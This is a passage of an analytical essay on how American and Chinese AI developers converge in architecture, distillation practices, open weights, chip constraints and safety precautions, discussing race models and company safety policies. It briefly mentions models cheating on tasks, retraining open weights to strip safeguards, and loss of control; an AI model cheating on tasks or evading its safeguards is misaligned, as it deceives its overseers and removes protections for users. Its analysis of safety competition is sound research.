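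An AI developer can try a competitor's method on a small model and measure the result, a test that generals who admired Prussia did not have. Sharman's doubt about whether governments can learn what works from war therefore applies much less to AI. Small tests can still mislead, because some methods fail only at large scale, as Muon did before Moonshot stabilised it.

### Papers, weights and people

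Developers in both countries publish papers in English, often with formulas and training settings. Open weights reveal more, because anyone who downloads them can see how the layers fit together. In November 2023 outside programmers noticed that Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, had the architecture of Meta's Llama with two components renamed. The company agreed to restore the original names. In 2026 the American coding company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

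Researchers also carry knowledge between the two countries. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Google and Facebook as a student. Tencent, another Chinese company, recruited Yao Shunyu from OpenAI in 2025. But Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the roughly 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work, so foreign experience helps but cannot be essential.

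Gilli and Gilli argued that stealth fighters are hard to copy because engineers cannot write down much of what they know. AI involves some of the same difficulty, since keeping thousands of chips working together for months takes practice. But software can contain part of that knowledge, and Moonshot, unlike aircraft makers, gives some of its production tools away. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, it has published its code for running its attention method quickly, for spreading experts across chips and for reinforcement learning.

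### Distillation

Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single V4 model to imitate them all. The dispute between the countries is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which American developers' terms of service prohibit. A company sends the competitor's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can learn good ways of solving problems this way, but the company learns nothing about the competitor's architecture or optimizer.

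OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and repeated the charge to a congressional committee in February 2026. That month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic did not publish the full logs, so outsiders cannot check who owned the accounts. It also used the episode to argue for restricting chip exports, which it already supported.

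DeepSeek replied to OpenAI's charge when *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025. The company said it had trained V3 on web pages, many of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but had not deliberately distilled those models. The Chinese government has called such American accusations groundless.

A model that misidentifies itself was not necessarily copied from the model it names, because it could have learned the name from web text. DeepSeek V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, which looks like a sign of copying. But in December 2023 Google's Gemini told some Chinese-speaking users that it was a model made by the Chinese company Baidu, and few people concluded that Google had trained Gemini on the outputs of Baidu's model.

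Even if Anthropic's figures are right, distillation can account for only part of the Chinese models' ability. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.04% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pre-trained K2. That could still matter in later training, when a modest set of excellent worked solutions can help, but it could not have supplied most of the model's general knowledge. Without more evidence, the most reasonable view is that distillation probably saved some Chinese developers time but does not explain why the designs look alike.

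### How far behind Chinese models are

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so researchers often use the lag between open and closed models to judge how far behind China is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177.

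The measured gap depends on the dates chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The gap then grew daily because no better open-weight model appeared. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and counting from that date gives 52 days.

Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag on its own general index had averaged four months since January 2026. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, compared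 with six to ten through most of 2025.

Public tests can overstate a model's ability, because developers may train on similar problems. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (2026), Amazon's announcement of its model, allows a more recent comparison, because Amazon tested rival models on both public tests and private tasks from its own businesses.

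| Test (higher is better) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public coding test (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Public office-automation test | 73.3 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| Public science test | 35.7 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 13.1 | 44.9 | 60.1 |

Kimi led on two public tests but trailed badly on both sets of private tasks. It also trailed on the science test, which was public, so the difference in results may reflect the difficulty of the work as well as familiarity with the questions. Amazon was promoting its own model, which beat Kimi on the private tasks, but Amazon had little reason to favour OpenAI or Anthropic over Moonshot, Kimi's developer.

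By Raschka's measure, the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. If the frontier moves twice as fast, a model three months behind is as far from the leader in ability as one six months behind used to be. Closed developers may also have stronger unreleased models, so the true lag is probably longer than these figures.

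### Chips

The two countries are least alike in computing power. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, citing military uses. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H800, to comply, but a year later the United States banned its export to China too. Nvidia then made the even weaker H20. The rules have changed since, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

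Chinese developers have had to work with less computing power. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for a total of 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used 11 times as many, 30.8 million, on more capable chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 matched or beat on most tests. In July 2026 Moonshot ran some of its own K3 tests on H20 chips instead of the H100s that the official test specified, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

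China can copy AI models more easily than chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. Even with the machines, a factory needs years of practice. Chip making is therefore like the stealth fighter in Gilli and Gilli's account, whereas any competent team can try a new attention mechanism once it is published.

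China's response is partly offsetting, because it counters America's advantage in hardware with more efficient software. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation per token as its previous model on million-token texts. It has also tested one of its main methods for running experts on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. But a shortage of chips cannot be the only reason for these designs, since Nvidia has no shortage of its own chips and also built Nemotron for efficiency. Any company that serves millions of customers benefits from models that are cheaper to run.

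### Openness

Chinese developers also had commercial reasons to release their weights. Krywko explains that Moonshot could use other companies' computers to spread K3 far beyond its own limited capacity. Releasing weights can also help a developer that is less well known abroad gain users, and customers who distrust a Chinese company can run its model on their own machines. The chip restrictions may therefore have encouraged openness as well as efficiency.

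American companies have partly followed Chinese ones in releasing open models. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. The American government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, had argued that open models could become global standards and so had strategic value. This is fairly good evidence that rivalry with China influenced American policy.

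Amazon gave a different reason for releasing Ergo's weights, saying that customers wanted control over their AI. TechRadar's headline also called the model "US-made" (Moore (2026), in *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*). The two countries have become more alike in releasing open-weight models, but only up to a point. Ergo ranks well below the leading closed models in Amazon's own figures, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has released the weights of its best model.

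### Rivalry, commerce or shared science?

Copying the rival, copying a common source and solving the same problem separately have all made American and Chinese models more alike. Jordan's coefficients and DeepSeek's citations show direct borrowing. The transformer and the modern mixture of experts come from a common source, Google researchers who published them in 2017, before the present rivalry in chips and chatbots began.

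Reasoning models are a mixed case. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek and Moonshot each published a method for training them with reinforcement learning. OpenAI had shown that such training worked but had not published its method, so both companies must have worked out much of it for themselves. The release of o1-preview was a demonstration point in Horowitz's sense, and it gave competitors a goal.

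It is unclear whether fear of the other country caused the borrowing. In their papers, the engineers justify each choice by cost, speed or test scores and do not mention a foreign threat, though technical papers rarely would. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, came closer in a 2024 interview, saying that China could not remain a follower in AI forever and that the shortage of advanced chips worried him more than money. He was expressing national ambition rather than fear of attack.

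Countries outside the rivalry provide a better test. France has no comparable quarrel with either power, yet the French company Mistral released a model in December 2025 whose design closely follows DeepSeek V3's. India's Sarvam also released mixture-of-experts models in early 2026, which *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares with American and Chinese ones. If developers without a dangerous rival adopt the same techniques about as readily, security competition is not needed to explain their spread.

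Commercial competition explains more. Waltz borrowed his account of states from the economics of firms, and AI developers are firms. A developer that ignores a cheaper kind of attention will pay more to serve each customer. Chinese companies copy one another for this reason, although they are from the same state. Prices have converged too. Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) observes that K3, unlike R1, was not a discount alternative to American models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability.

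A neorealist could reply that governments encourage this competition because they fear each other. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American officials justify support for the industry by the need to stay ahead of China. State backing probably increases funding and urgency. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the companies' own incentives, since a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars would attract investment even if the two countries were friendly.

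Security rivalry has had its clearest effect on chips, where it has made the two sides less alike. Without the export controls, Chinese developers would probably still use Muon and mixtures of experts, but they would train on far more of the Nvidia hardware that their American competitors use. They might also have had less reason to use computing power efficiently, which would have left American companies with fewer Chinese methods to borrow.

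## Does competition make rivals' AI safety precautions alike too?

American and Chinese developers adopt each other's attention methods and optimizers because a small experiment soon shows whether they save computing power. Safety precautions are harder to judge. Prussia's admirers could study its two victories, but a precaution that works leaves no such event to observe. Suppose a company delays a model for three months so that it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and nobody makes one. The company cannot prove that the delay mattered, and its competitors can see only the delay.

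The company also bears the cost of its precautions alone, while everyone benefits from an averted disaster, including competitors that took no care. Waltz's firms match a cheaper rival to keep their customers, but they seldom lose customers by being less careful than a rival, unless buyers or governments insist on care. Competition could still make precautions converge by pushing every developer down to a similarly low level.

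### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this worry mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
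3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, for enmity, runs from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

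Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and expects 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team then has reason to cut as well.

The two teams stop cutting safety when both reach 0.5, where each expects a payoff of 0.25. A team that then moved alone to 0.4 or 0.6 would expect only 0.24. Each team now expects half the payoff it had with complete safety, and the winner causes a disaster half the time.

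The general rule comes from balancing two effects. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, and winning is worth e × s more to it than letting another team win. The cut also adds x to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time among n teams. The two effects balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. The model has separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster.

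| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Four teams, enmity 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. So does knowing more about capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that learns its lead is small will cut precautions to stay ahead. In the middle column, each team's safety rises in proportion to its capability, so the least capable teams take the fewest precautions.

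The model assumes a race with one winner, after which only the winner's precautions matter. It also assumes that any added caution slows a team down, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that all teams feel the same enmity. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can react to each other, and some precautions barely slow them down. When nobody knows any team's capability, the teams in the model choose equal safety levels because they start out identical, so the model does not show that different companies in different countries would end up alike. It does explain why sensible teams might all take less care than any of them would like.

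### When restraint can hold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model AI competition without a finish line. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. When the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, both hold development to the pace of safety research. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

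Suppose, as a simplification, that two firms' profits grow by 10% a year when both race, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the yearly risk of disaster is constant once they get ahead of safety research. The firms are then better off both holding back than both racing only if that risk exceeds 5% a year. Even above 5%, each firm may fear that the other will not hold back.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar structure. Under its payoffs, a player who always develops unsafely can expect to beat a careful rival by a wide margin if no disaster occurs. Careful play by both sides can be stable only if unsafe play carries at least a 51.5% chance of disaster, and it is the only stable outcome above 92.1%. These thresholds depend on the size of the game's prizes, so they are of little use for judging the real risk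 of AI. But the main finding, that players take more risks when they fall behind, agrees with the 2013 model's prediction about laggards.

The two models disagree about whether information makes competitors safer. In the 2013 model, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that secret capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. They differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that keep choosing can slow down while a rival does and speed up if it cheats, provided they can see the cheating. Developers do keep choosing, so the later model is the better guide here. However, many developers use their strongest models internally for some time before anyone outside sees them.

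By September 2026, the heads of several leading American companies were asking for restraint. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter. Such proposals come with conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published that July, noted that under similar calls earlier in the year, a pause would start only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms, and no company had offered to stop first.

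### What developers do now

Seven researchers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. They used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. This section compares four kinds of precaution, using the index's findings and Chinese and American documents.

| Precaution | American developers | Chinese developers |
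|---|---|---|
| Published framework for severe risks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | None from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai; one from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab |
| Risk assessment, including tests for dangerous capabilities | Graded C+ at the three leaders, D+ at Meta, D− at xAI | Graded F at all three companies |
| Outside evaluation | OpenAI strongest; Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of some risk reports | A state-affiliated institute runs assessments that companies can register for |
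| Release of weights | Best models mostly closed | Best models mostly open |

The overall scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4, run from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for the French company Mistral. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but the gap between the highest and lowest American scores is larger than the gap between these averages. Musk's xAI scored 0.65, below both Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba (0.87). The three leading companies, all American, are the most careful of the nine. That fits the prediction that trailing companies cut corners, though leading companies also have more money for testing.

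The grades do not show the two countries converging. Between the winter 2025 index and this one, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and Meta rose from D to D+. Z.ai fell from D to D−, DeepSeek fell from D to F, and Alibaba stayed at D−. The institute had added indicators on military use and safety incidents, so the two editions are not strictly comparable.

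The index also rewards disclosure, so it may understate what Chinese companies do in private. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. The reviewers credited Z.ai with some safety research built into its products, and they credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

Whether a company publishes its model's weights matters more for safety than most of the grades do. A company that runs its model on its own computers can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of these things to the copies people have downloaded, and a competent programmer can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of highly capable models. Some American companies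 have partly followed them, so competition may be spreading a practice that removes precautions.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic also promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

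On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that promise in a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It attributed the change to "a collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now publishes stricter recommendations for the whole industry but says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

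Few developers have written so plainly that rivals were a reason to loosen a precaution. But the policy says the situation it describes had not yet arisen, so Anthropic was responding to competition it expected. The policy also refers to developers in general, not specifically to Chinese ones.

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for the change. It said its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments. A company has reason to cite its rivals to justify such a change, but unclear test results are a real obstacle for any pledge that depends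 on thresholds.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block requests about chemical and biological weapons. It also says it remains free to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone closely involved, notes that earlier versions already allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old pledge was therefore weaker than its reputation, but dropping it still removed a public standard that outsiders could use to judge the company.

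The new policy ties some commitments to what competitors do. If Anthropic has a model able to automate much of AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the model is safe. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them. If one competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

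This amounts to a written promise to copy safer rivals. But the first condition would be hard to meet while the best Chinese models trail by a few months. The others require Anthropic to know what precautions its competitors take, which is hard to find out when a company has no published framework.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the index panel's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped commitments to pause near danger thresholds. According to the index, some of them made their commitments depend on what competitors do. The American developers have converged on a lower level of this precaution.

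### Precautions that spread

Anthropic had hoped for what it calls a race to the top, and it can point to some success. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind published one eight months after. Anthropic says both are broadly similar to its own. The timing fits copying, but the companies also had a shared reason to publish, because the British government had asked leading developers to release their safety policies before an international summit in November 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since required frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

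Some companies also adopted filters for biological weapons similar to those Anthropic switched on in May 2025. Anthropic describes the cost of these safeguards as reasonable, whereas a company that paused could lose its place among the leaders. The precautions that spread between companies thus seem to be those that hardly slow them down.

China has also adopted safety precautions, though often in form before practice. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments and restated them that July, without DeepSeek. Some had also signed the commitments that developers from many countries made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Compliance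 was patchy everywhere, and none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. The Shanghai AI Lab went further, publishing a framework and test results that built on international practice.

By 2026 Chinese companies themselves showed signs of change. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, reported in September that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and in October that Moonshot had curbed its Kimi models' ability to assist cyberattacks.

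Precautions may spread most easily in cybersecurity, because the danger is visible. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown software flaws, and some of its runs cost less than $50. Any developer can test its own model on the same task. *AI Safety in China* reports that a Chinese state-affiliated institute had earlier tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse. Such demonstrations give rivals visible evidence that a precaution is needed, somewhat as visible proof that a weapon works leads them to copy it. Loss of control over an advanced AI has had no equivalent demonstration, and the same institute ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

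Rivalry can also lead governments to tighten control over who may use a model. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department used its export powers to order the company to suspend it, citing national security. The department allowed the model back on 1 July. China introduced AI export controls that autumn, although Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open weights. Such measures can reduce misuse, but a government that wants to keep a capability from its rival does not necessarily want its own developers to slow down.

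### Does talk of a race create one?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that fear of losing a race leads governments to give up safety rules they would otherwise want. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow innovation a great deal, and that the extra speed makes a country safer.

His evidence is strongest against the first assumption. By one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safeguards for speed gains only a brief lead. His case against the second assumption is weaker, because much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, and no one knows whether those findings apply to AI. The rapid spread of AI is also a problem for his own proposal, because if a Chinese developer can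 match an American model within months, strict American rules alone cannot keep a dangerous capability out of use.

Talk of an AI race with China has influenced American politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race. But the ban did not become law, and California and New York went on to regulate frontier developers. As Abiri acknowledges, companies have commercial reasons to oppose rules even without a foreign rival, so it is hard to tell how much deregulation the fear of China causes and how much it justifies.

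Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, contend that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding an AI race. Whichever side raced could be overtaken by the other, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of what it had built. Losing control would harm winner and loser alike, unlike the dangers of earlier arms races. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If so, American policy could create the competitor that policymakers fear, much as American and Soviet planners each prepared for a first strike that the other side did not intend.

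Two of the three had earlier disputed the usual picture of the race in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The paper explains that supporters of racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. It argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes the other side more likely to race too.

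The disagreement is largely about how likely a disaster is and whether both governments believe the risk is real. Fudenberg and Koh's results support both camps, since racing is rational at low risk and restraint at high risk. A shared interest in avoiding disaster is not enough if Washington and Beijing estimate the danger differently, or if each doubts that the other takes it seriously. Direct talks could help. China and the United States began an AI dialogue in May 2026, but were still working out the next steps in October, after their presidents had met.

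*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars in this literature tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, but that there could be an arms race in its military applications.

If they are right, theories about armies should predict AI developers' behaviour only loosely. Governments buy bombs to frighten enemies, whereas most of an AI company's customers want help with their work. A precaution that makes a model more reliable, such as training it not to cheat on tasks, can attract those customers and spread through competition. A precaution against a rare catastrophe does little for any one buyer, so companies lack a commercial incentive to take the precautions with the highest stakes.

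The line between tool and weapon is also less clear than it was. A system that writes working attacks on software is useful to both a bank's security team and an army. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

Nuclear history suggests another reason why precautions spread slowly between countries. Hatz summarises a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that rivals could share simple safety methods fairly easily, but that sharing complex ones required close technical contact and trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. An AI developer faces the same difficulty if the only way to prove that its safeguards work is to let a competitor examine the model.

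### How each state imposes precautions

Chinese regulators can compel developers more directly, and they mainly use this power to regulate what models tell the public. Since 15 July 2026, any platform hosting companion chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users has had to submit a security assessment. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down their features for creating such chatbots before the deadline.

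Yet the companies had some influence. According to *AI Safety in China*, regulators removed requirements that industry would have struggled to meet, but strengthened the protection of children. Enforcement can also be erratic. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, cites a 2025 report that found it "campaign-style" and "selective and uneven".

Regime type shows most clearly in what the state tries to prevent. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes political requirements written into China's technical standards for generative AI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around a conference in Shanghai, found that regulators cared mainly about information security and political content, and much less about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Chinese developers generally treated safety as compliance.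 Several people in those conversations also said that American chip restrictions left them with less computing power for testing. They had an interest in saying so, but testing does compete with training for the same chips.

The two systems look more alike on catastrophic risk. *AI Safety in China* notes that China's revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no new legal requirements. The American executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary evaluations. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* reports that several agencies share the work in each country, with none clearly in charge. Mistral, which is based in a democracy and subject to the European Union's AI law, came last in the index, so democratic government does not guarantee careful developers.

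Democracies may make it easier for outsiders to find out when a company breaks its commitments. Californian and European rules require public frameworks, journalists can compare one version with the next, and employees can raise concerns with the press. The index found no public whistleblowing policy at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. But even in the United States, a written policy can be misleading. The reviewers thought Meta's was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.
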